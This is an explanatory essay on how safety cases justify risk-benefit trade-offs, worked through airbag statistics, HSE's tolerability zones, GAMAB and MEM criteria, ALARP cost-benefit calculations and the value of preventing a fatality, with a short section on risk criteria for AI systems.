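# Proportionality and trade-offs in safety cases: how risk-benefit decisions are justified and who makes them

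## Why safety is a matter of degree

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Companies and public bodies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms and military aircraft. In the last few years, researchers have also started writing them for artificial intelligence, including the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI. Judging what is "acceptably" safe is difficult because no useful system is free of risk. Somebody has to decide how much risk to accept in return for what the system does, and how much money and effort to spend on reducing that risk.

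A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a landing door in a block of flats that opens when the lift car is on another floor, so that a resident can step into the shaft. Risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity. *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), by a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, gives the usual simple formula, which multiplies the two. If the door fault occurs once in 50 years and one fault in ten kills somebody, the risk is one death in 500 years of service. An interlock, a device that keeps each landing door shut until the car arrives, would reduce the risk to one death in 50,000 years if it prevented 99 faults out of 100. The risk that remains is called the residual risk. It remains because the interlock can jam, or a mechanic can bypass it and forget to restore it.

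In this example, the building's owner is the duty holder, the person or organisation legally accountable for controlling the risk. In the safety case, the owner would claim that the lift is acceptably safe for residents' everyday use, and support this with inspection records, tests of the interlock and the fault history of that model. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites a much-used definition from a British defence standard, under which a system is acceptably safe only "for a specific application in a specific operating environment", so a case for carrying residents does not cover firefighters using the same lift in a burning building.

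### Why zero risk is not on offer

The owner could eliminate the shaft hazard by removing the lift. Residents would then use the stairs, where some would fall, and ambulance crews would have to carry patients down by hand. Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. The SCSC working group observes that people making safety decisions usually ask what happens if the product fails, and suggests that they also take into account what happens when it works.

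Precautions also cost money. In *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) put the cost of the safety technologies covered by American vehicle standards between 1968 and 2019 at over $1 trillion in 2019 prices, including the extra fuel that heavier cars burn. They put the benefits at $17.3 trillion, so on average the money was well spent. But an average over 52 years does not show that each further precaution would repay its cost, and money spent on one precaution is not available for another.

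A precaution can also do harm, and the car airbag is an unusually well-documented example. The bag must fill after a crash begins but before the driver's head or chest reaches the steering wheel. A typical European airbag holds 35 litres of gas and fills within 25 milliseconds, according to the *Road safety factsheet* (2024) from the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), a British charity. American bags usually hold 60 litres and have to inflate even faster. Their designers wanted them to protect drivers who wore no seat belt, and in 1983 only 14 percent of American drivers buckled up, according to *Special Crash Investigations* (January 2010), a report from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The force needed to stop an unbelted adult in a fast crash can kill someone who is already against the cover when the bag inflates,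 even in a slow crash.

SCSC illustrates the trade-off with an early US estimate that airbags had saved 4,000 car occupants and killed 60 who would otherwise have survived their accidents. At about 67 lives saved for each life lost, hardly anybody would oppose airbags. The working group treats this as a case where the harm and the benefit fall on the same person, and calls the comparison relatively trivial because both are measured in lives.

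NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), the rule that required a new generation of airbags, estimates that airbags had saved 5,303 people by March 2000, 85 percent of them drivers. The regulator's investigators had by then confirmed 158 deaths from airbags: 92 children, 60 drivers and 6 adult passengers. The 60 deaths in the early estimate match the drivers alone. The two figures SCSC repeats therefore very probably leave out the children, although SCSC describes the 4,000 as car occupants in general.

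Splitting the count by seat shows how much this matters. The table compares the 2000 figures with NHTSA's count from late 1996 and a later one from its *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008). All the numbers are running totals.

| Count up to | Drivers saved (estimate) | Drivers killed by airbags | Front passengers saved (estimate) | Children and adult passengers killed by airbags |
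| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 1996 | 1,500 | 19 | 164 | 32 |
| Spring 2000 | 4,496 | 60 | 807 | 98 |
| January 2008 | 21,066 | 91 | 4,716 | 193 |

By 1996, airbags had saved about 79 drivers for every driver they had killed. On the passenger side, they had saved about five people for every one killed, and 31 of the 32 killed were children. A single ratio for all occupants would not have helped a parent decide where to put a baby seat.

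NHTSA kept working to reduce airbag deaths even though airbags saved more lives than they took. Manufacturers made the bags less forceful from the 1998 models onwards, and a public campaign persuaded parents to move children to the back seat. In cars with passenger airbags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70 percent in 1995 to about 90 percent in 1999. Over their first 27 months on the road, the 1998 models had a rate of airbag deaths 66 percent below that of the 1996 and 1997 models, which the agency attributed partly to design and partly to changed habits. Confirmed deaths fell from 53 in 1997 to one in 2008. The early death toll was therefore not an unavoidable consequence of saving lives with airbags, and a good ratio of benefit to harm does not show whether the same benefit could have come with less harm.

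The later totals are larger, and they also show how uncertain the estimates of benefit are. SCSC gives 50,457 lives saved from 1987 to 2017. *Airbags*, an overview by Mueller from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, gives 70,059 through 2019, also based on NHTSA's estimates. The two extra years explain only part of the gap, since the estimate for 2019 is 4,330. About 10,000 of the additional lives must come from a change in how NHTSA made its estimates. NHTSA explains that it can only estimate lives saved, because nobody can know exactly what happened in every crash. Its count of deaths from airbags, more than 290 between 1990 and 2008, comes from investigators who examined crashes individually. The revision to the number of lives saved is over thirty times as large as that count. Airbags still save far more people than they kill, but in a closer case an uncertainty of that size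 could decide the answer.

The benefit also depends on the setting. In 2000 NHTSA expected airbags to save more than 3,200 people a year once every light vehicle had them, if Americans kept wearing seat belts at the 1997 rate of about 67 percent. If belt use rose to 85 percent, it expected airbags to save about 2,400, a quarter fewer. This is one reason a safety case has to name the use and the setting it covers.

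### How Britain came to ask for safety cases

Habli and colleagues at the University of York trace safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor site. The offshore oil and gas industry followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. Most recently, safety cases were extended to high-rise housing after 72 people died in the Grenfell Tower fire in 2017.

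The change came with a different kind of regulation. Under a prescriptive rule, the regulator would tell the lift owner which interlock to fit and how often to inspect it. An inspector could check both quickly, and whoever drafted the rule would be responsible for whether they were enough. Under a goal-based rule, the regulator sets the result, such as keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP, the British test), and the owner chooses how to achieve it. The reasoning, according to Habli and colleagues, is that the people who build and run a system know best how to make it safe, and that detailed standards fall behind in industries that change quickly.

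An owner who chooses the precautions must argue in the safety case that they are sufficient, because the owner can no longer rely on showing that every item on a list is in place. The argument has to explain why the residual risk is acceptable and why a further precaution would not be worth having.

The organisation making the argument also has an interest in its conclusion. A Nimrod aircraft that the Royal Air Force lost over Afghanistan in 2006 had a safety case. The official review warned authors against concluding first that the aircraft is safe and then looking for evidence to support it. Habli and colleagues favour safety cases, but they accept that the method can become mere paperwork, and they accept critics' point that there is little evidence it works as a form of regulation. They say industries have adopted it because it looks sensible. That seems a fair assessment, since regulators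 have turned to safety cases after accidents, but this history doesn't show that accidents fell as a result.

### Two senses of proportionality

Writers on safety cases use "proportionality" for two different things, often without saying which.

Proportionality of risk reduction means that the effort spent on reducing a risk should match the size of that risk. A lift owner who learns that the door fault kills one person in 500 years of service has good reason to buy an interlock. Once the rate is down to one death in 50,000 years, a second interlock at the same price would prevent far less harm. Habli and colleagues use this sense when they ask for a "proportionate approach to risk reduction", and they add that safety should not unjustifiably compromise other values such as fairness and human autonomy.

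Proportionality of scrutiny concerns how much testing, analysis and independent review a system should get before anyone relies on it. SCSC's guidance is meant to produce assurance cases (the general term for safety cases and similar arguments about other properties) that are "proportionate to the confidence required". Habli and colleagues say scrutiny should increase with how critical the system is, how novel it is, and how uncertain its assessors are about the system and its surroundings.

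The need for precautions and the need for analysis often rise together, since a dangerous system usually requires both. But a system can need one without the other. A steep old staircase is a considerable risk that everybody understands, so it needs a handrail and better lighting, and further analysis would add nothing. A new type of lift controller might turn out to be very safe and need no extra precautions, but nobody could know that without a good deal of testing. People who confuse the two needs may argue that a system needs little testing because its risk is low, when testing was the only way to establish that. The opposite mistake is to offer extensive analysis of a known risk instead of the precautions that would reduce it.

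### What measurement leaves open

Better data would improve all of these decisions but would not settle them. Even if NHTSA had known in 1996 exactly whom airbags had saved and whom they had killed, it would still have had to decide whether saving five passengers for each one killed was good enough. It would also have had to decide whether a child's death counts the same as an adult's, and whether it matters that a driver could avoid most of the danger by wearing a belt and sitting ten inches back, while a baby in a rear-facing seat could not protect itself.

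Ricardo Martinez, a physician who ran NHTSA at the time, later asked, "What do you do when life-saving equipment turns out to be life-taking?" He answered that the priority was to do no harm. That is a respectable principle in medicine, and it gives more weight to deaths that a device causes than to deaths it fails to prevent. Someone who counted every death equally could accept all the same figures and still disagree. NHTSA faced the same kind of choice in its 2000 rule. It did not know how much protection it could demand for unbelted adults in fast crashes without putting children and short women at greater risk, so it chose the lower of two proposed test speeds, 40 kilometres an hour, and said that it was resolving the uncertainty "in favor of minimizing risk" for the people who had been most exposed.

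Value judgements also enter earlier, when somebody decides what to count. The $17.3 trillion in benefits that Simons and colleagues report includes a sum for lost quality of life. The benefits come to $3.7 trillion if only economic losses are counted. Vehicle standards pass on either basis, but a precaution with a narrower margin could pass on one and fail on the other, and the analyst could not use crash data to decide between them. Even the formula for risk involves a value judgement, because it gives the same result for one death a year for a century as for a single accident that kills a hundred people, and many people would not regard these as equally bad.

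"Acceptably safe" is a judgement, informed by measurements, about how much risk people may reasonably be asked to bear. SCSC states that there is "no single measure of acceptability for risk", and that the units for measuring risk and the amount people accept both vary by field. Where a field has no agreed criterion, SCSC leaves it to the risk's owner to set one that respects exposed people's right to a reasonable expectation of freedom from harm.

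## Choosing the criterion for an acceptable risk

Regulators and engineers use several criteria to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the same system can pass one and fail another. Suppose a town wants to replace its bus service with a driverless shuttle. A regular passenger on the existing service has a yearly risk of 8 in 100,000 of dying in an accident on it. On the shuttle the risk would be 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000. (Both figures are invented, and far too high for a real bus.)

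### Fixed limits

The simplest criterion is a ceiling on the yearly risk to any one person. According to Fischhoff, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, this appeals to regulators because officials settle the ethical and political questions once, when they set the limit, and technical staff can then check compliance mechanically. A ceiling also protects everyone equally, because no benefit to other people can justify putting someone above it.

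The limit is difficult to choose. A common one is 1 in a million a year, and the shuttle's risk is 50 times that. If the town chose 1 in 10,000, the shuttle would pass with a risk of half the limit. A limit on its own also gives the operator no reason to make the shuttle safer once it has passed.

Another objection comes from *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), in which Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains how it makes decisions. Analysts who have to show that nobody's risk exceeds a limit often assume very unrealistic worst cases. They then overestimate the risk, which alarms people and leads to precautions that cost far more than they are worth.

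### Three zones instead of one line

HSE considered two alternatives to a fixed limit. The first is to compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents, but this sets no upper limit on the risk a person may have to bear. The second is to require state-of-the-art precautions everywhere, but then a furniture maker would have to keep its workshop as clean as a medicines factory.

HSE's framework combines all three approaches by dividing risks into zones. A risk in the top zone is unacceptable whatever the benefit, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. A risk in the bottom zone is "broadly acceptable", and HSE would not usually ask for more precautions, although the duty holder must still take any that are reasonably practicable. Risks in the middle zone are "tolerable", which means that people live with them for the sake of a benefit, provided that the duty holder assesses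 them properly, reviews them from time to time and keeps them ALARP. Keeping a risk ALARP involves comparing the cost of further precautions with the risk they would remove. HSE stresses that tolerable does not mean acceptable to everyone. Society as a whole may be willing to live with a risk that some of the people exposed to it would refuse.

HSE puts the upper limit on the yearly risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who are exposed for the good of society as a whole. The broadly acceptable zone starts below 1 in a million for both groups. The shuttle, at 1 in 20,000, falls in the tolerable zone. It is within the limit, but the town could not approve it on that number alone. If a cheap extra sensor would halve the risk, the shuttle would not be acceptable without it.

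HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. With 10,000 regular passengers, the shuttle would cause an average of one death every two years. If more than 2 percent of those deaths came from accidents that killed 50 people each, the frequency of such accidents would exceed this limit. The criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations, and HSE warns that it may not suit very different risks. But the calculation shows why the town should consider how many people a single accident could kill, as well as how many deaths to expect overall.

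HSE says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction and 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying, both well below the limit for workers. HSE took enforcement action on domestic gas in the late 1990s even though it killed only about 1 person in 1.5 million a year, which is inside the broadly acceptable zone, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants at risk. HSE also expects duty holders to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimate, and in its experience good practice is enough to control the risk in most cases.

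HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's yearly risk of death would be above 10 in a million, a tenth of its general limit for the public. It is stricter about new housing because refusing permission costs little compared with making an existing site safer. This limit does not cover transport, and the shuttle's risk would be five times as high. But the reasoning seems relevant, since the town can demand a safer shuttle much more cheaply before it buys a fleet than afterwards.

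### At least as good as the existing system

Railway engineers often use a comparison instead of a limit. The French criterion *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. The shuttle meets this criterion because it has 5 deaths per 100,000 passengers a year, compared with 8 for the existing system. Because the comparison covers the whole system, the designers may accept slightly more injuries from closing doors if the new design prevents enough collisions.

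GAMAB is easy to explain, and it prevents a service from becoming less safe. The European Commission used similar reasoning for its first common safety targets for railways, which were meant to ensure that safety performance did not fall in any member state.

A comparison is only as good as its baseline. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) describes the method that EU law prescribes for assessing changes to a railway. The assessor can show that a risk is acceptable by applying a code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. Van Veen points out that the method deals with changes to an existing system and is based on the premise that the current situation is safe.

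GAMAB assumes that the existing system's risk is acceptable, which may be wrong. If the town's buses had a yearly risk of 20 in 100,000, a shuttle at 15 would pass GAMAB and still exceed HSE's limit for the public. If the buses were at 3 in 100,000, a shuttle at 5 would fail, even though it would pass against the riskier buses. The result also depends on whether the town compares the shuttle with its buses, with private cars or with the safest shuttle on the market.

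### Minimum endogenous mortality

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the natural death rate of the age group least likely to die and allows a new technology to add only a small fraction to that rate, so it does not require an existing system for comparison. The trade magazine Global Railway Review describes MEM as a limit on individual risk, in contrast to ALARP, which focuses on costs and benefits.

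The usual railway version assumes a yearly death rate of about 2 in 10,000 for children between 5 and 15. It allows any one technical system to add about a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000, because people use many such systems at once. The shuttle fails because it would add a quarter of the assumed death rate, five times the limit.

MEM works for technologies with no predecessor, and it ties the limit to a death rate that can be observed, though the choice of one twentieth is a convention. MEM also ignores what happens if the town rejects the shuttle. Passengers would keep riding buses, which also fail the test, with a risk eight times the limit. For every 10,000 passengers, about three more would die each decade than on the shuttle. Rejecting the shuttle makes sense if the town can get a better one soon, but otherwise applying MEM would leave passengers at greater risk.

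The town must still choose a criterion if it follows a technical standard. The European railway safety standard *EN 50126-2:2017* (2017), for example, does not set safety targets for specific railway applications, so an operator who follows it needs to get them from another source.

### A balance of benefit and risk

The town could also compare all the shuttle's benefits with all its harms and accept it if the benefits were greater. For the existing 10,000 passengers this looks easy, since expected deaths would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 a year and any time saved would be a further benefit. But a better service attracts new passengers. If another 10,000 people started riding, expected deaths would rise to one a year, more than on the old buses, even though the risk to each passenger would be lower than on those buses. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the extra journeys are worth and how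 dangerous the new passengers' previous transport was.

This criterion covers more of what people care about than the others do. But it permits a large risk to a few people if enough others gain a little, which is the main reason for combining it with a limit on individual risk.

| Criterion | Yearly risk allowed, per 100,000 people | Result for the shuttle (5 per 100,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed limit of one in a million | 0.1 | Fails |
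| HSE's upper limit for the public | 10 | Passes, if the risk is also ALARP |
| GAMAB, compared with the town's buses | 8 | Passes |
| MEM, usual railway figure | 1 | Fails |
| Balance of benefit and risk | No set figure | Depends on how the town values the benefits |

The criteria give different results for the same estimate of the shuttle's risk. An operator who chose the criterion after seeing the estimate could pick one that the shuttle passes. A safety case is therefore more convincing if the operator chose the criterion beforehand and gave reasons for it.

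### Where the numbers came from

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, used the risks that people were already running to try to work out how much risk society accepts. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) explains his method assumed that accident records show consistent patterns in how the public uses technology, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to guide later decisions.

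Starr estimated the deaths and the benefits from activities such as driving, flying and using electricity. He concluded that people accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. On that rule, doubling the benefit would justify eight times the risk. He also suggested that people judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

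Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote the upper bound that Starr's approach led him to recommend for nuclear power, a yearly risk of about 1 in 10,000 per person, which he based on the risks of routine living. HSE later used the same figure as its limit for the public. The quotation also contains a much lower design target, but gives it both as 1 in 100 million and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is ten times as high. Anyone who wants to use that target would first need to find out which figure Starr meant.

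Otway and Cohen reran Starr's analysis with his own data and found that the results depended heavily on how they handled it. Part of the evidence for the third-power rule was that miners in more dangerous jobs earned more. Because only part of a miner's wage is payment for danger, Otway and Cohen subtracted about $2 an hour for the ordinary work, and the relationship became roughly a straight line. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was a power of 1.8. For involuntary ones it was about the sixth power, but that fit used only the three data points that remained after they left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit.

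The two fitted curves also crossed, so the data did not support a constant factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks. The benefit estimates were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it, while Otway and Cohen got only about $100 from the output of the utilities. They credited Starr with stating the proper caveats but worried that others were treating his results as laws of behaviour.

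The other objection is that people can run a risk without consenting to it, a problem that more accurate data would not remove. The biologist Lederberg made a version of this point in a newspaper column in January 1970. He could reduce his own risk from electricity by paying for safer wiring and better appliances, but he had no comparable way to protect himself from a nuclear accident, and wrote that he was "not sure where I could emigrate". Starr protested that he had set out to describe the balance society had struck, not to advocate it as a standard.

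That defence is fair to Starr, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to use the pattern as a standard. A passenger who rides the town's buses because she cannot afford a car has accepted their risk in Starr's sense, but she may not know what the risk is, and she might think it outrageous if she did. Otway and Cohen also note that smaller coal mines had higher accident rates than larger ones and generally paid less, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that miners agreed to take more risk in return for more pay.

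HSE bases its numbers partly on similar comparisons. It supports the one-in-a-million boundary by pointing out that people accept risks at least that large when they use gas and electricity or travel by air. The limit for workers comes from its earlier work on nuclear power stations. HSE says the upper limits were derived for the activities that are hardest to control, and that they reflect international agreements.

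The criterion for accidents killing 50 people comes from a more political source, the decision about industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks there, and ministers judged them to be just tolerable after improvements. This is a better basis than behaviour alone, because identifiable people made the decision and had to defend it in public. But the criterion turns a judgement about one site into a general rule, and that judgement does not show that Canvey's residents agreed.

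Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, treat the tolerability of risk as a social and political question about who bears the risks and who gets the benefits. They observe that people seem to tolerate deaths on the road more readily than in aircraft or trains, and that the United States tolerates gun deaths that many other societies do not. If so, a risk criterion borrowed from another industry or country needs to be justified again for its new setting.

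### Criteria for AI

AI has no agreed equivalent of HSE's limits. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have filled the gap by setting their own risk tolerances, which elected representatives and regulators should set instead. Some developers of frontier models have set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards are required. Unlike HSE's limits, these thresholds don't cap the yearly risk of death.

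GAMAB is hard to apply when an AI system does something no earlier machine could do. The obvious alternative is to compare the system with a person. Automotive engineers use the term "positive risk balance", which includes the expectation that automated vehicles will crash less often on average than human drivers. Comparison with people can produce a much less demanding target than MEM.

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the standard for safety-critical AI, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. The public may also want AI to be safer than the average human. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a judgement that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths in accidents that a human driver initiates. If the town applied that factor to its buses, the shuttle's yearly risk would have to be below 1 in 1.25 million,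 which is stricter than HSE's broadly acceptable boundary. Beating the human average seems a sensible minimum for a system that replaces a human driver, but these objections are good reasons to require more.

One proposal for machine learning would divide the safety case into two arguments, one for a numerical target and the other for ALARP. Either argument could be inadequate alone. A system that misreads one stop sign in 200 might be as good as anyone can reasonably make it and still be too dangerous for a driverless car. A developer with only a target could stop work once the system met it, even if a cheap improvement was available.

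The proposal uses a mobile factory robot that has to recognise when a worker has given it right of way. The dangerous error is detecting a signal that the worker never gave. The developers first define where the robot will operate and set a target, such as no more than one false detection in a given number of cases. As they build and analyse the model, they keep improving it until the gains no longer justify the effort. The record of this work supports the ALARP argument.

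Developers use final tests on representative, previously unused data to argue that the robot meets the numerical target. They also decide how confident they need to be, for instance by allowing less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly concluding that the robot meets the target. At that confidence level, a target of one false detection in 10,000 cases would require about 92,000 independent test cases with no false detections. Once the robot is in use, developers monitor whether its surroundings still match the test conditions, because the result may not hold in a different setting.

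The separation makes it easier to see which evidence supports which claim. But engineers have little data on how much each precaution reduces the risk from a machine-learning system, so a team that finds no further gains might only have run out of ideas. The proposal also leaves open how to set the target. Developers who derived it from MEM could get a very different number from those who compared the robot with a human forklift driver.

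European law leaves a similar choice open. Article 9 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers risk management for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and control those it cannot eliminate. The remaining risk from each hazard, and from the system overall, must be "judged to be acceptable". The article sets no numerical limit or other criterion for that judgement. It requires testing against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are defined in advance and appropriate to the system's purpose, but does not specify what they should be.

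Two providers of similar recruitment software could measure the same rate of wrongful rejections and reach opposite conclusions. One might find the rate acceptable because human recruiters make more mistakes, while the other might decide that no applicant should face that much risk. Each would have to defend its choice of criterion as well as its measurements.

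## Weighing the cost of a precaution against the risk it removes

The driverless shuttle fell in HSE's tolerable zone, so the town could not approve it without taking every further reasonably practicable precaution. The ALARP demonstration is the part of a safety case that deals with this requirement. The duty holder applies established good practice, lists further precautions that might help, and estimates how much risk each would remove and what it would cost. The duty holder then compares the costs with the benefits and checks whether errors in the estimates would change the answer.

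### The rule in *Edwards*

The comparison between cost and risk comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a mine road. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The mine's owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the precaution out only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

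The owner therefore has to take a precaution even when it costs somewhat more than the risk reduction is worth. The owner also has the burden of proof, so poor evidence is a reason to take the precaution.

The judges gave no numbers. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns the test into a ratio, and a duty holder may refuse a precaution only if

cost of the precaution ÷ benefit of the risk reduction > disproportion factor.

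With a factor of 3, a duty holder could refuse a precaution that prevents £10,000 worth of harm only if it cost more than £30,000. HSE has no formula for choosing the factor and knows of no authoritative case law on it. People also disagree about whether the factor should exceed 1.

### Good practice and the list of options

Most safety decisions are made without a calculation. A lift owner who fits the standard interlock does not have to work out what it is worth, because the people who established the standard have already considered the risk, cost and technical feasibility. HSE accepts reliance on a standard if it is relevant and covers all the risks, but the owner still holds the legal duty.

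Copying the rest of the industry is not enough. HSE warns that even a universal practice may fail to reduce risks ALARP, and the rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), also distinguishes good practice from general industry practice. Standards go out of date as technology improves, and some were never complete. According to *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which HSE wrote for inspectors of major hazard sites, most guidance for onshore industries does not deal adequately with risks to the public.

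Where good practice does not settle the matter, the duty holder lists further precautions and compares each with the present situation. Designers of a plant that has not yet been built use as their baseline an option they know is reasonably practicable. HSE also expects duty holders to consider locations separately, because barriers along a whole railway might cost far too much, while a barrier at one dangerous crossing could be well worth it.

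The duty holder must then adopt the option, or combination of options, that leaves the least risk without grossly disproportionate cost. It may not lawfully choose an option that protects people less just because that option is much cheaper.

The list of possible precautions is a weak point. HSE tells its inspectors that a risk is ALARP if neither they nor the operator can identify another plausible precaution. A short list could therefore mean that the plant is very safe or that nobody looked hard enough for precautions.

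### HSE's chemical plant

HSE illustrates the calculation with a chemical plant that has 25 years left to run. An explosion there would kill 20 people and injure 340, and analysts put its likelihood at 1 in 100,000 a year. The company calculates the benefit of eliminating this risk by multiplying the number of people harmed by the money value of each harm, then by the yearly likelihood, then by 25 years.

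| Harm | People | Value of preventing each (2003) | Benefit over 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | 360 | | £9,283 |

The total is small because the explosion will probably never happen. On these values, one explosion would do about £37 million of harm to people, but the chance of one in 25 years is only 1 in 4,000.

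With a disproportion factor of 1, the company could refuse any precaution costing more than £9,283. The limit rises to £27,849 with a factor of 3 and to £92,830 with a factor of 10, which HSE rounds to £93,000. A £50,000 blast-prevention system would be optional with a factor of 3 but compulsory with a factor of 10. HSE thinks a factor above 10 is unlikely in this case and would expect the company to justify any factor below 10.

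These limits apply to a precaution that removes the risk completely. A precaution that only halved the likelihood of an explosion would have a benefit of about £4,640, and the cost at which the company could refuse it would also halve.

### Which costs count

The company may count the cost of installing, operating and maintaining the precaution, training staff, and any shutdown needed solely to fit it. It may also count a lasting loss of output if the precaution slows the plant. HSE excludes costs that fall on other people and "gold plating", which means pricing a deluxe version so that the precaution looks unaffordable.

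If an offshore platform stops pumping for a month while engineers fit a new valve, the oil stays in the field and the operator can sell it later. The operator may therefore count the interest lost through the delay and some extra running costs as part of the cost of fitting the valve, but not the full value of the oil. If shutdown costs strongly influence a decision not to fit the valve, the operator has to show that fitting it during planned maintenance would not change that decision.

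HSE does not consider whether a company can afford a precaution. If it did, people working for a struggling firm would have less legal protection than those working for a rich one.

Savings from a precaution reduce its cost and do not count as safety benefits. Suppose a precaution costs £50,000, prevents £4,000 of injuries and saves £10,000 in damage to equipment. Subtracting the saving from the cost gives a cost-to-benefit ratio of 10. Adding it to the benefit instead would give a ratio of 3.6 and make the precaution much harder to refuse. HSE allows savings to be added to the benefit when the damaged equipment itself protects people, as in a plant that treats hazardous waste, and acknowledges that this favours safety.

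### Comparing precautions on a pipeline

Pipeline operators use a slightly different form of the same test. They divide the yearly cost of a precaution by the number of deaths it would prevent each year, which gives the cost of preventing one death. They then divide that by the value of preventing a fatality, the sum analysts assign to one prevented death. *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026), from the UK Onshore Pipeline Operators' Association (UKOPA), works through two invented pipelines using a value of £2.5 million and a recommended factor of 10.

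| Pipeline and precaution | Yearly cost | Casualties prevented per year | Cost per casualty prevented | Ratio to £2.5 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suburban: extra patrols | £2,700 | 0.000264 | £10.23 million | 4.1 |
| Suburban: protective slabs | £3,125 | 0.000364 | £8.58 million | 3.4 |
| Rural: protective slabs | £9,375 | 0.000370 | £25.35 million | 10.1 |
| Rural: thicker pipe | £25,000 | 0.000401 | £62.28 million | 24.9 |

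Both suburban precautions are well below 10, so the suburban pipeline is not ALARP as it stands. The rural pipeline's operator can refuse the thicker pipe, but the slabs are borderline. The method is cautious in one respect, because pipeline analysts generally count people with life-changing injuries as casualties and the calculation values each casualty as a death.

UKOPA leaves open whether the suburban operator should take one precaution or both. If patrols still removed about 60 percent of the remaining risk after the slabs were in place, the two together would cost about 5.7 times their benefit compared with the present situation, which is below the ratio of 10. But adding patrols to a pipeline that already had slabs would cost about 23 times the benefit. HSE tells inspectors to judge every option and combination against the same baseline, and read literally, this would require the operator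 to pay for both. An inefficient precaution can pass this test if it is bundled with an efficient one, so it makes sense to calculate the extra benefit of each precaution as well.

### The value of preventing a fatality

The money values in the chemical-plant example date from 2003. UKOPA got its £2.5 million by adjusting the £1 million that HSE used in 2001 for retail prices up to 2025, and treats it as a minimum. If the injury values rose in the same proportion, the benefit of preventing the explosion would be about £17,400, and the spending limit at a factor of 10 would be about £174,000.

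There is no single current figure. Adjusting the £1,336,800 in HSE's 2003 table for the same inflation would give roughly £3 million. Ireland's utilities regulator requires a figure of at least €3.1 million in 2022 prices, which it took from the national transport infrastructure agency after finding that no other Irish statutory body used a comparable one.

HSE's £1 million also came from road transport. In a parliamentary answer (Hansard, 2002), a minister gave the government's value for preventing a death on the roads or railways as £1.14 million in 2000 prices. The values in HSE's checklist include medical costs, lost output and a sum for human cost (suffering and the loss of life itself).

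Economists usually estimate the human cost from what people would pay for a slightly lower risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £25 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £2.5 million to prevent one expected death. Nobody knows in advance whose death it would be, so the figure is not the price of a particular person's life. It is also not an expense that someone would otherwise have to pay. A letter in the trade magazine TransportXtra, *2m fatal accident value is not the cost to society*, quotes the transport department's statement that its casualty values "do not represent actual costs incurred".

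One objection is that people are bad at answering questions about tiny risks. Someone who offers £25 for a reduction of 1 in 100,000 may also offer £25 for a reduction twice as large, which halves the implied value of preventing a death. Willingness to pay also depends on income. Using one average for everybody prevents an operator from spending less on protecting poor neighbourhoods, but the decision to use one is a moral choice that cannot be justified by survey results.

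Analysts also disagree about whether all deaths should have the same value. HSE doubles the value for deaths from cancer. RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, commissioned *The Value of Preventing a Fatality, Phase 1 (T430)* (2006) to find out whether people regard all railway deaths alike and, if not, what range of values to use.

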